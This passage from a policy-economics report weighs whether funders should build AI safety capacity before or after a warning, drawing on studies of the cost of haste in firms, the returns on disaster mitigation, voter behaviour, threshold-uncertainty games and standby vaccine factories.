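which is lowest at 24 months, when it is $12 million. Finishing in 12 months would cost $15 million, but so would taking 48. A project that has fallen behind could therefore save money by speeding up.

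Whether a funder should wait can depend on the shape of this curve. Suppose the safety capacity in the running example takes 24 months to build at the normal pace, and the average warning lead is also 24 months. Building now is still worth 10 if the capacity is sure to be ready in time. The table shows what waiting is worth if the funder can choose how fast to build once the warning comes.

| Construction time after the warning | Chance of finishing in time | Value of waiting if halving the time doubles the cost | Value of waiting if half the normal cost is overhead |
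|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 37% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 12 months | 61% | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| 6 months | 78% | 7.6 | 11.3 |

If halving the time doubles the cost, the best crash programme takes about nine months and waiting is worth 8.4, so the funder should build now. If half the normal cost is overhead, she can afford to hurry more and should wait.

### What companies paid for speed

Dierickx and Cool write that crash research programmes typically produce less know-how than programmes that spend the same total over a longer period. They cite studies from 1967 and 1968 by Scherer and Mansfield as evidence.

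Mansfield later compared about 200 Japanese and American firms in *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (1988). The Japanese firms innovated substantially faster and at lower cost in some industries, notably machinery, but not in others, such as chemicals. Their advantage was large when an innovation was based on technology from outside the firm, but they seemed to have none when the technology was their own. Because the study compares different firms, it doesn't show what it would have cost any one of them to finish sooner. It suggests that a team may be able to save both time and money by adapting what others have already developed. A new safety institute could do this with existing tests, but not for a problem that nobody has solved.

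The clearest measurement of the cost of haste concerns companies expanding abroad. Vermeulen and Barkema (2002), in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope*, followed 22 large Dutch companies from 1967 to 1992, during which they made 741 foreign expansions. The study compared each company with itself over time, using its return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of what it owns) and allowing for its size, debts and range of products. Each foreign subsidiary raised the return by

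0.412 − 0.108v

percentage points, where v is the average number of subsidiaries the company had added per year since it first went abroad. By this estimate, a company that opened ten subsidiaries in ten years gained about 3.0 points. One that opened ten in five years gained only 2.0, so doubling the pace cost it about a third of the benefit. At more than about four a year, further subsidiaries would have reduced profitability.

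Vermeulen and Barkema attribute the loss to managers' limited capacity to absorb experience. Each subsidiary brings unfamiliar customers, officials and staff, and a company that opens the next one too soon has not yet learned from the last. Companies also gained less from each subsidiary when they expanded into more countries or lines of business, or when they expanded in bursts. Vermeulen and Barkema believe that a burst overloads managers, and that in the quiet years that follow, managers forget what they learned. If research teams are similar, a funder who doubles a field's budget one year and freezes it the next may get less for her money than one who spends the same total evenly.

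A company that opened two subsidiaries a year gained less from each than one that opened a subsidiary every two years, but after ten years it had 20 subsidiaries instead of 5 and was more profitable overall. Most companies in the sample did not expand fast enough to lower their overall profitability. That may be because the study included only companies that survived the whole period, which would leave out any that failed from expanding too fast. The estimated penalty for speed is also uncertain, falling from 0.108 to 0.066 when the calculation includes all four features of the expansion together.

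Results from the oil and gas industry point the other way. *Time Compression (Dis)Economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated how cost varied with construction time in 459 projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. On average, a company could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing it a month sooner. About 88 percent of the projects would have been cheaper if they had gone faster, while going faster would have raised the cost of the other 12 percent.

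Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida conclude that the costs of haste exist but are less common than researchers had assumed. Companies were better at saving money through speed if they were larger, had more experienced managers, or were building in richer and more stable countries. An inexperienced organization that builds slowly may therefore be unable to speed up cheaply, which is a concern for a new government agency.

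*The right speed and its value* (Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2015), an earlier study of the same industry, takes as a premise that acceleration is costly, so it is not evidence against this finding. A working paper by the same researchers explains that they built the trade-off between lost revenue and higher cost into the model they used to estimate each company's speed. Using data on facilities from 1996 to 2005, they tested whether investors value a company more highly if it is inherently good at building quickly. They found that investors do, especially if the company is well governed, can raise money cheaply and gets good value from its research.

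*Fast-mover advantages* examines when companies entered the Atlantic market for liquefied natural gas between 1996 and 2007. Companies with a proven ability to build faster than their competitors could wait for more uncertainty to resolve before committing, because they ran less risk of finding the market already taken. This effect was stronger for investments that were harder to reverse, as the theory of option value predicts. A safety funder might likewise benefit from paying early for experienced managers, standing contracts and tested procedures, because these make it less dangerous to postpone the rest of its spending.

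### Can a latecomer catch up?

Dierickx and Cool were interested in whether established companies could keep their lead, since a newcomer might never catch up if know-how takes years to accumulate. Knott, Bryce and Posen (2003), in *On the Strategic Accumulation of Intangible Assets*, tested this in the pharmaceutical industry by estimating how companies' stocks of know-how grew and what those stocks contributed to production. The stocks stopped growing fairly soon, and a newcomer could reach the same level by matching an established company's spending up to that point, so the slow build-up of knowledge was not enough to keep rivals out.

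The leaking bathtub helps explain this result. As the water rises, more drains away, until the leak equals the flow from the tap. If 25 percent of a company's knowledge becomes obsolete each year, steady spending brings that knowledge to 90 percent of its maximum in about nine years. At 3 percent a year, the rate Cook and Corlouer assumed for safety research, it would take 77 years. If safety knowledge becomes obsolete faster than they assumed, a late start is less of a disadvantage than their model suggests, but whatever a funder builds early needs constant upkeep.

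The drug companies' experience doesn't show that expertise can be built quickly at low cost, though. A newcomer that matches an incumbent's yearly spending takes as long as the incumbent did. Knott and colleagues found that the wait was short enough for companies competing over many years, but it may be too long for a funder with two years' warning of a disaster.

### What company data leave out about safety research

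None of these companies was assigned its pace at random. A well-run company may build quickly and cheaply because it is well run, and a project may be slow and expensive because the ground was unstable or the government changed its mind. Vermeulen and Barkema controlled for fixed differences between companies, but speed would still look harmful if a company rushed abroad because its home market was failing.

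Oil facilities are also a poor model for research. Engineers know roughly what a finished refinery looks like, and delay is often just waste. Researchers looking for a reliable way to detect deception in AI models don't know which approach will work, so they may need the results of one attempt before they can choose the next. The foreign subsidiaries may be a better comparison, since their managers also had to learn as they went, but a subsidiary's success could be measured from its accounts. Without a comparable measure of how much safety a research programme has produced, nobody can calculate how much was lost by rushing it.

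A company can build expertise quickly by hiring experienced people from its rivals. But if every safety funder speeds up at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and the field will gain only as many as it can train. Company data may therefore understate the cost of speed. On the other hand, companies often keep their discoveries secret, while safety researchers publish much of their work, so newcomers can learn from it without repeating it.

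### Whether AI labour removes the constraint

All these measurements come from a time when people did the work. If AI systems can do safety research, a funder could in principle add a thousand researchers in an afternoon, without recruiting or training anyone. Dierickx and Cool give a similar example, in which Canon avoided having to build a service network like Xerox's, which was extensive and would have been hard to copy. Canon designed photocopiers that needed much less servicing, and this made part of Xerox's network obsolete. AI labour might likewise make a large stock of trained researchers partly obsolete.

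That would require AI to supply researchers' judgement as well as their labour. If agents can write and run a hundred experiments in a week but cannot tell which ones matter, a few experienced people have to judge the output, and their time limits how much the field can absorb. Adding more agents would then lengthen the queue of results waiting to be judged. A funder who expects AI to do most of the research therefore has some reason to train people who can check it.

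AI can probably shorten tasks whose results are quick to verify, such as programming a test, running it on many models or searching through logs. Drafting a law or an emergency plan may also take less time. AI is less likely to speed up getting other people to agree to either one, because a legislature holds hearings and votes on its own timetable, and opponents may use any delay the rules allow.

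Trust is even harder to build quickly. Dierickx and Cool quote Kenneth Arrow's remark that anyone who has to buy trust already has doubts about what they have bought. AI companies are unlikely to give an agency their confidential records until it has shown that it can protect them, and showing this takes time.

Monitoring deployed systems also takes calendar time, although more computing power can reduce some of that time. A developer who monitors 12,000 users for a month collects as many user-months of data as one who monitors 1,000 users for a year. If a failure is equally likely at any moment, both have the same chance of seeing it. If the harm appears only after six months of use, as a gradual loss of skill might, the developer who monitors for one month will not see it.

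These slow steps limit how much a funder gains from faster research. Suppose the 24-month programme is 12 months of engineering followed by 12 months of negotiation and legislation. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the programme still takes just over 13 months. With an average warning lead of 24 months, the chance of finishing in time after a warning rises from 37 to 58 percent. At the original cost of 10, waiting is then worth 9.5, slightly less than building now. If AI also halved the cost, building now would be worth 15 and waiting only 10.5, because a funder who builds now also benefits from cheaper labour.

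The same AI systems may also speed up the development of dangerous ones. If they made the engineering twice as fast but halved the average warning lead, the chance of finishing in time would fall from 37 to 22 percent, because the negotiation would still take a year. The prospect of better research tools does not necessarily justify delay either. In Gan's model, an immediate pause achieved most of the possible risk reduction even when research productivity later tripled.

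A funder could instead start the slow work now and leave the engineering until the warning comes. Suppose the negotiation and legislation account for 2 of the total cost of 10, and AI can do the engineering in just over a month. Ignoring upkeep, this plan is worth 15.4, compared with 10 for building everything now. It works only if the slow part can come first. A government can pass a law before the inspectors' software exists, but it can't learn how well the software works in practice until somebody builds it.

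## Disaster preparedness: measured returns and why governments underinvest

The studies of firms measured the cost of hurrying but not the value of preparing. The best evidence of that value comes from floods, storms and earthquakes, which happen often enough for researchers to compare places that prepared with places that didn't. American studies find that preparing usually pays for itself several times over, and that the federal government has spent far more on relief after disasters than on reducing the damage beforehand.

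### What a dollar of mitigation saves

In disaster policy, "mitigation" means lasting measures such as raising a house above flood level or strengthening a bridge. The best-known estimates of its value come from the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit. Its original study found that mitigation grants from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) saved $4 for every $1 spent, according to PreventionWeb's *National Institute of Building Sciences issues new report*. The institute's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) covered 23 years of grants from FEMA and two other federal bodies, and raised the figure to $6.

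The benefit in these ratios is the present value of the future losses that mitigation prevents. The Institute's list of what mitigation achieves includes saving lives, protecting property and reducing disruption to daily life, so the ratios measure the gain to society and not just the government's savings on repairs. The table gives the ratios in the Institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2020). (The amounts are rounded, so they do not always divide exactly.)

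| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Saved per $1, all hazards | River flood | Wind | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting modern building codes | $1 billion a year | $13 billion a year | $11 | $6 | $10 | $12 |
| Building to a higher standard than the code | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | $4 | $5 | $5 | $4 |
| Strengthening existing buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | $4 | $6 | $6 | $13 |
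| Strengthening utilities and transport | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 | $8 | $7 | $3 |
| Federal grants | $27 billion | $160 billion | $6 | $7 | $5 | $3 |

The return depends as much on the protective measure as on the hazard. For earthquakes, a dollar spent strengthening existing buildings saves $13, while a dollar of federal grants saves $3.

The return also depends heavily on the discount rate, because a strengthened building saves money over many decades. The 2018 study used 2.2 percent, a rate based on the cost of borrowing. A project that saves the same amount every year for 50 years and returns $6 per dollar at that rate would return about $4.30 at 4 percent and about $2.70 at 7 percent. It would still be worth doing at 7 percent, but a project that returned $2 per dollar at 2.2 percent would not.

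The ratios are forecasts, because most of these savings lie in the future. Some of the Institute's funders also had an interest in the result. FEMA paid for the original study of its own grants, and *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) lists the International Code Council, which writes building codes, among the funders of earlier editions. The figures may still be right, but these concerns make an estimate based on actual damage more valuable.

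### Why the next dollar may save less

The ratio for federal grants is an average over the projects that officials approved. If officials approve the best projects first, the next project will save less per dollar than that average. Suppose a state has ten projects that cost $1 million each and would save $11 million, $10 million and so on down to $2 million. Funding all ten would save an average of $6.50 per dollar, but an eleventh project that continued the pattern would save only $1 million, just enough to cover its cost.

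The difference would be smaller if some of the best projects remained unfunded, either because the money ran out or because officials chose projects for political reasons. An average ratio can't show whether a government is in this situation, so it is much better evidence that past spending was worthwhile than that any particular increase would be.

### The county records

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used actual disaster damage to estimate the return on preparedness spending and examined whether voters reward governments for it. For almost all of the 3,141 US counties, they combined records of disaster damage, federal spending on relief and preparedness, and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control, training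 and emergency planning.

From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The gap grew over the period. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness, and before the 2004 election it spent $68.18 and $0.53. (These figures exclude firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism. With them, preparedness spending in the last period was $3.55.)

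Healy and Malhotra estimated what preparedness saved by comparing the damage in each county during one election cycle with preparedness spending there in the previous two. They controlled for permanent differences between counties, national changes from one cycle to the next, and earlier damage and relief. They found that 1 percent more preparedness spending reduced later damage by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105 percent reduction was worth $49.4 million. One percent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, which gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

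A levee also protects people in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the interest rate is 4 percent a year and that preparedness loses 6 percent of its effectiveness annually, so the benefit in each four-year cycle is worth about 0.68 times the benefit in the one before. The series 0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 and so on adds up to about 2.1, which brings the total to roughly $15.

The standard error of the 0.105 implies a 95 percent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one cycle. The conversion to dollars is also rough, because it applies a percentage estimated across all counties to the national total. But the whole range is above $1 and the estimate uses recorded losses, so it is good evidence that past preparedness saved more than it cost.

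Healy and Malhotra caution that the estimated return is an average, and that the best project still unfunded would probably save somewhat less per dollar. Their equation also implies diminishing returns. If its coefficient of 0.105 held for large increases, doubling preparedness spending would reduce damage by about 7 percent and save about $4.90 per extra dollar in one cycle. The last extra dollar would save about $3.40, still a good return.

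### What voters rewarded

The party that holds the White House gains votes by spending on disaster relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of the vote there by almost 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

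The spending followed a similar pattern. Counties received 1.8 percent more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no significant relationship with vote share.

Healy and Malhotra divided relief by who received it and found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore have been rewarding the payments rather than relief in general. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a government that paid them to prepare.

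Counties did not receive relief at random, and a president who sends money may also visit or appear on local television, which could itself win votes. Voters also do not always reward relief spending. The government delivered more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early reports of a mishandled response mattered more to voters than the money that followed.

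### Do voters oppose prevention?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters want disaster relief and have little interest in prevention. Election results cannot establish that, because a voter may value flood protection without knowing that the government has paid for any. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023.

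In the first survey, 69 percent of respondents wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Before the survey introduced the distinction, respondents wrote their thoughts about disaster spending, and about as many brought up prevention (30 percent) as relief (33 percent).

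Gilens and colleagues then described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Paying for prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as paying for relief, compared with not increasing spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

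People may say this to a researcher but vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues looked at referendums. They found 11 from 1990 to 2022 that state legislatures had put to voters and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all referendums put to voters by state legislatures over a similar period. This supports the surveys but doesn't prove that prevention is popular everywhere, because some of the votes took place soon after a disaster and legislators probably avoid proposing measures they expect to lose.

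The two studies may have reached different conclusions because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had spent, while the voters in the county data had to find out for themselves. The obstacle may therefore be that voters don't notice prevention. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. A 2022 study cited by Gilens and colleagues found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

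Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, told officials that voters were unlikely to punish them for spending on prevention. But Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes him as setting three conditions: the spending must not be wasteful, both parties must support it, and officials must explain why it is needed. The first condition might be hard for AI safety programmes to meet, since few voters could judge whether a programme was wasteful.

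### Federal grants in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 FEMA cancelled its main programme for preparing communities before disasters, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), and called it "wasteful and ineffective". According to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026), the decision stopped about $3.6 billion in funding for nearly 700 projects. Two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for President Trump in 2024. Republican and Democratic lawmakers objected but did not prevent the cancellation.

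Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that FEMA could not eliminate the programme, and in March 2026, with the money still frozen, he ordered the agency to take steps to restore it. Less than three weeks later FEMA opened applications for $1 billion. By then the president had gone a year without approving any state's request for the mitigation money that usually accompanies a major disaster declaration.

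The interruption delayed work that communities had already planned. WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026) reports that Hickory, North Carolina, was still waiting for money to protect a wastewater plant from flooding, and that Hillsborough's plan to move a pumping station off a floodplain had stalled. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that other communities had to scale back long-planned projects. The Oregon Department of Emergency Management's *Following Pushback from Oregon Officials, Federal BRIC Mitigation Funding Resuming* (2026) says that several Oregon projects FEMA had selected in the 2023 funding round had still not received awards in March 2026. A funder estimating lead times should include funding delays like these as well as construction time.

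CBS News reports that the reopened programme also stopped paying for mitigation planning. Planning is usually a cheap first stage, so the cut saves little money and may lengthen the lead time for communities' next projects.

Later announcements show FEMA funding mitigation again, though relief still dominated at least one of them. Tulsa Today's *FEMA Approves Disaster Funding* (2026) reports $160.4 million for recovery in four states in September and $2.3 million for mitigation. Its example mitigation projects add up to about $5 million, so one of its figures must be wrong, but relief was at least 30 times as large either way. Lawrence's *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (2026) reports that in November FEMA offered $400 million to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants.

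The concern raised earlier about staged investment was that nobody would stop a failing programme. BRIC shows that a government can also stop a programme without waiting to see whether its projects succeed. Restarting a dispersed team of safety researchers is harder than restarting work on a pumping station, which a town can usually resume from the same drawings.

### Why governments prepare too little

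Voters easily notice a relief payment, but when a levee holds, they have to imagine the flood it prevented before they can credit the politicians who built it. Healy and Malhotra looked for signs that voters respond to larger projects, which should be easier to see, and found none. But they had no measure of news coverage, and voters may not know about even a large drainage scheme.

Some evidence suggests that publicity helps preparedness spending win votes. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, the president's party, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, so this result is only suggestive. Together with the evidence from hypothetical governors,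 it makes poor visibility the best-supported explanation.

A second explanation is that voters can't distinguish useful prevention from waste. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians who know their own motives and voters who don't. In the model, voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet still re-elect them at very high rates.

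A made-up example shows how such distrust could work. Suppose 80 percent of mayors are honest. An honest mayor proposes a large flood programme in 10 percent of terms, when engineers find a real danger. A corrupt one proposes it in 60 percent of terms, to reward friendly contractors. Voters who see such a proposal should therefore lower their estimate of the probability that the mayor is honest from 80 to 40 percent. An honest mayor who wants to be re-elected may then decide not to propose the programme even when the danger is real. Relief raises less suspicion because voters can see the damage it repairs.

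Gilens and colleagues found little sign of this distrust. Their respondents did not see the risk of corruption or waste as a strong reason to prefer relief, and most of those with little trust in government still put prevention first. The county data also show no sign that voters punished spending on preparedness, but this is weaker evidence, because politicians who feared punishment would have avoided spending that might provoke it.

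People may also oppose preparedness spending because they don't know its benefits. A study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), attributes opposition to missing or mistaken information about what preparedness achieves, not to a lack of experience with disasters. But Gilens and colleagues point out that the typical respondent in that study wanted to give 48 percent of a $100 million disaster budget to preparedness, a far larger share than the government gives.

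People may also prepare less because they expect relief. Healy and Malhotra calculate that federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. A county that expected 59 cents back would keep only 41 cents of each dollar of damage it prevented. It would reject a project that cost $1 and saved $2, because its share would be 82 cents. But a $1 project that saved $7.37 would still be worth about $3 to the county, so expected relief can't explain why anyone would neglect projects as good as the average one in the data. It also doesn't explain neglect by the federal government, which pays for the relief and would save money by preventing the damage.

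There is some evidence that households rely on government relief. In the 1990s, only 20 to 27 percent of households in areas at high risk of flooding had flood insurance, and Healy and Malhotra cite research showing that the government often compensates for the lack of insurance. But households may also have been unaware of the risk or unable to afford the premiums, so low coverage doesn't establish that they were counting on relief.

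Short terms of office are a more familiar explanation. A president who pays for a levee may have left office before the next major flood. To test this explanation, Healy and Malhotra separately examined projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45 percent of preparedness spending. These projects reduced damage about as well as the rest, and voters did not reward them either. Spending in the year before an election also had much the same effect on votes as spending over three years. Healy and Malhotra therefore doubt that short horizons are the main cause. However, a project finished within one term may not prevent any damage until the next, so the results for these projects don't completely rule out short horizons as the cause.

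New Orleans shows how far a long project can slip. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived. Public attention faded much faster. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named flood protection as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2 percent ranked it first. (The two questions differed, so the real decline was probably smaller.)

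The benefits of preparation may also go to somebody else. A levee can protect the county downstream, and the county that pays for it cannot charge its neighbours. Healy and Malhotra found no significant effect on the vote from spending in the five nearest counties. Voters do sometimes pay to protect other people. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, mainly to protect the Central Valley. The measure won 67 percent of the vote in Los Angeles County and 56 percent in Orange County, which most of the spending would not directly affect. Those voters lived in a single state that could tax all of them, whereas countries that share a danger have no common government to do that.

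### Games in which nobody knows how much is enough

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of players to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. The groups almost always succeeded when they knew how much was needed, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. They failed when the required amount was uncertain. Science News' *Game theory suggests current climate negotiations won’t avert catastrophe* describes a version in which a known threshold of 150 poker chips was replaced by an unknown number between 100 and 200.

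In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg measured how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) summarize the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of ten players received €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. The players could announce non-binding targets and pledges beforehand.

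When the players know the threshold is 150, they can reach it if each buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for a total of €6. A player who refuses while the others buy theirs saves €6 but loses €15, plus €0.75 from the missing chips. So contributing is in her own interest if she trusts the others to contribute too.

Uncertainty about the threshold changes this calculation. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range raises the group's chance of safety by about 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays brings her total to €0.20, so she will not spend €1 on it. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they should all want someone to buy it. If the range is only 145 to 155, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 10 points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer. A player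 gains from buying a chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. The table compares this calculation with the results from ten groups in each version.

| Threshold | Value of another expensive chip to its buyer (cost €1) | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Depends on whether it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
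| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Players bought enough only when it was in their individual interest, although the 40 percent figure is based on only ten groups, four of which succeeded. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed most of the uncertainty but did not help any group avoid disaster. The results imply that modest scientific progress may do nothing for cooperation.

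In practice, better information would arrive partway through, after people had already formed habits. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, its players lost 90 percent of their remaining money. The threshold was either a known $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. In two versions, an unexpected warning before the sixth round narrowed the range to $84 to $156 or to $108 to $132. The narrower warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably so. The wider one did not have these effects.

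For AI, the equivalent of the threshold might be the amount of safety work needed before systems reach a dangerous level of ability. Estimates of that amount span a far wider range than the thresholds in these games. A safety institute that reduced this uncertainty would help each government decide for itself, but the experiments give little reason to expect governments to then cooperate without a binding agreement. The games may overstate the chances of cooperation, since no player gained by racing ahead of the others, as AI developers might.

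### Which lessons apply to AI safety capacity

The benefit-cost ratios themselves don't carry over to AI safety. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because they had more than 9,000 observations of damage in counties that had prepared to different degrees. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. In the running example, safety capacity returned 2 to 1, but only because we assumed the risk had a 20 percent probability. At 2 percent, the ratio would be 0.2 to 1.

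Common AI harms such as fraud and cyberattacks are different because they recur and can be counted. If companies had to report incidents, researchers could eventually compare losses before and after a protective measure, or between places that adopted it and places that didn't. The results would help justify spending to prevent those harms, but they would provide little evidence about loss of control unless the same measures worked against both.

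Floods also recur, so anyone who builds defenses late can still prevent later losses, whereas a single irreversible catastrophe would leave no second chance. Delay is therefore more harmful for AI than the flood studies suggest, and funders cannot use repeated failures to learn which capacity works.

Levees are likely to last longer than most AI safety methods. Healy and Malhotra's total of $15 per dollar spent depends on preparedness losing only 6 percent of its effectiveness a year. If it lost 25 percent a year, their method would give about $4. Tests written for one generation of AI models could lose their value even faster.

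The political obstacles also apply to AI safety, and some may be worse. Malhotra has extended the argument to pandemics in an article for Good Authority. An averted AI accident would be at least as hard to see as an averted flood, and voters would find it even harder to tell a useful safety team from a wasteful one. Independent evaluators who publish their results could help with both problems.

Visible measures can attract too much money. Healy and Malhotra contrast neglected flood defences with airport security, which received large sums after the attacks of September 2001. They think airport security may have received too much attention. A dramatic AI accident could similarly draw too much money towards measures that would have prevented that particular accident.

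California's flood bonds suggest how a funder might prepare for such a moment. In January 2005, experts were already calling the Central Valley's levees a "ticking time bomb", but the state took large-scale action only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Because the disaster struck elsewhere, California still had time to act on a danger it had already identified. A government that had drafted an AI safety law and costed the staff to enforce it could likewise move quickly after an accident abroad. That work would not help if the first serious accident were the one the government needed to prevent.

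## Standby vaccine capacity: what happened when governments paid for it

Much safety capacity, unlike a levee, consists of people and equipment that must perform on the day of an emergency. The best-documented attempt to pay for such capacity in advance is in vaccine manufacturing. Health officials expect another pandemic but don't know when it will come or which virus will cause it, and manufacturers can't expand quickly once it starts. Economists have made a strong case for spare factories, but the United States had paid for some before COVID-19, and they were not ready when the pandemic began.

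### What an earlier vaccine was worth

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. On this assumption, factories able to make 3 billion courses a year (a course is the full set of doses for one person) were worth $17.4 trillion over two years if half the capacity was ready in January 2021 and half in April. Having all of it ready in January would have added $1.3 trillion, so each month's delay to half the capacity cost about $430 billion. Vaccine makers were charging $6 to $40 a course, so they would have received very little of the benefit of speeding up.

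The table gives the estimated benefit of adding another billion courses of annual capacity, in billions of dollars.

| Annual capacity already planned | Extra capacity opens in April 2021 | Extra capacity opens in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion courses | 1,940 | 1,273 |
| 3 billion courses | 989 | 576 |
| 4 billion courses | 540 | 257 |

Each billion courses already planned roughly halves the value of the next billion. Delay also reduces value, but in the middle row a factory that opens in July still has 58 percent of the value it would have had in April, because a pandemic goes on doing damage for months or years.

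In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Ahuja, Athey and colleagues compared the vaccine capacity governments bought in 2020 with the amount the team's model had recommended that August. Governments had to decide how much capacity to install before trials showed which vaccines worked, knowing that some of it would be wasted. The team projected in February 2021 that, with the recommended amount, the United States would have finished vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, and the world in October 2021 instead of June 2022. They estimated the extra benefit at $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world. More vaccines had succeeded than the model had predicted, which the team says may have been luck, so a planner in 2020 could not have counted on quite such a good return.

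### The case for building before the next pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) extended the argument to future pandemics. Using records of epidemics since 1600, the paper estimates that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1 percent chance of starting in any year. It proposes spending $60 billion on factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year on upkeep, which should be enough to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months.

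The model compares building in advance with waiting for the pandemic and then building as fast as possible. Building in advance finishes the job about seven months sooner, and its expected net gain over waiting is $504 billion, counting only the next serious pandemic. A programme half the size would gain $303 billion, so the second $30 billion of construction adds less than the first but is still well worth spending. Halving the probability of a pandemic lowers the gain from the full programme to $293 billion.

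The value of preparing early depends heavily on how much capacity a crash programme could add. Glennerster and colleagues assume that during a pandemic the world could install capacity for at most 4.5 billion vaccine courses a year, however much it spent. This is an extreme form of the cost of haste that Dierickx and Cool described in companies. If the true limit were higher, preparing early would gain less. Ahuja and colleagues report that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, which gives some reason to think it might be.

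The three papers' estimates are not independent. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan helped write the other two papers, and they took most of their own cost and vaccine supply figures from Castillo and colleagues, who had relied on news reports and interviews with industry experts.

A country would not need to wait for an international agreement to benefit from preparing. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's games with an uncertain threshold, players usually lost money by contributing more on their own.

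### Paying for factories or for doses

A government can order doses, or it can pay a company to install a production line. Castillo and colleagues prefer paying for the production line, because a company with an order for doses can save money by building a small factory and filling the order slowly. Customers then wait in a queue, where one can get its doses sooner only by delaying another, whereas extra capacity speeds up delivery for the whole queue.

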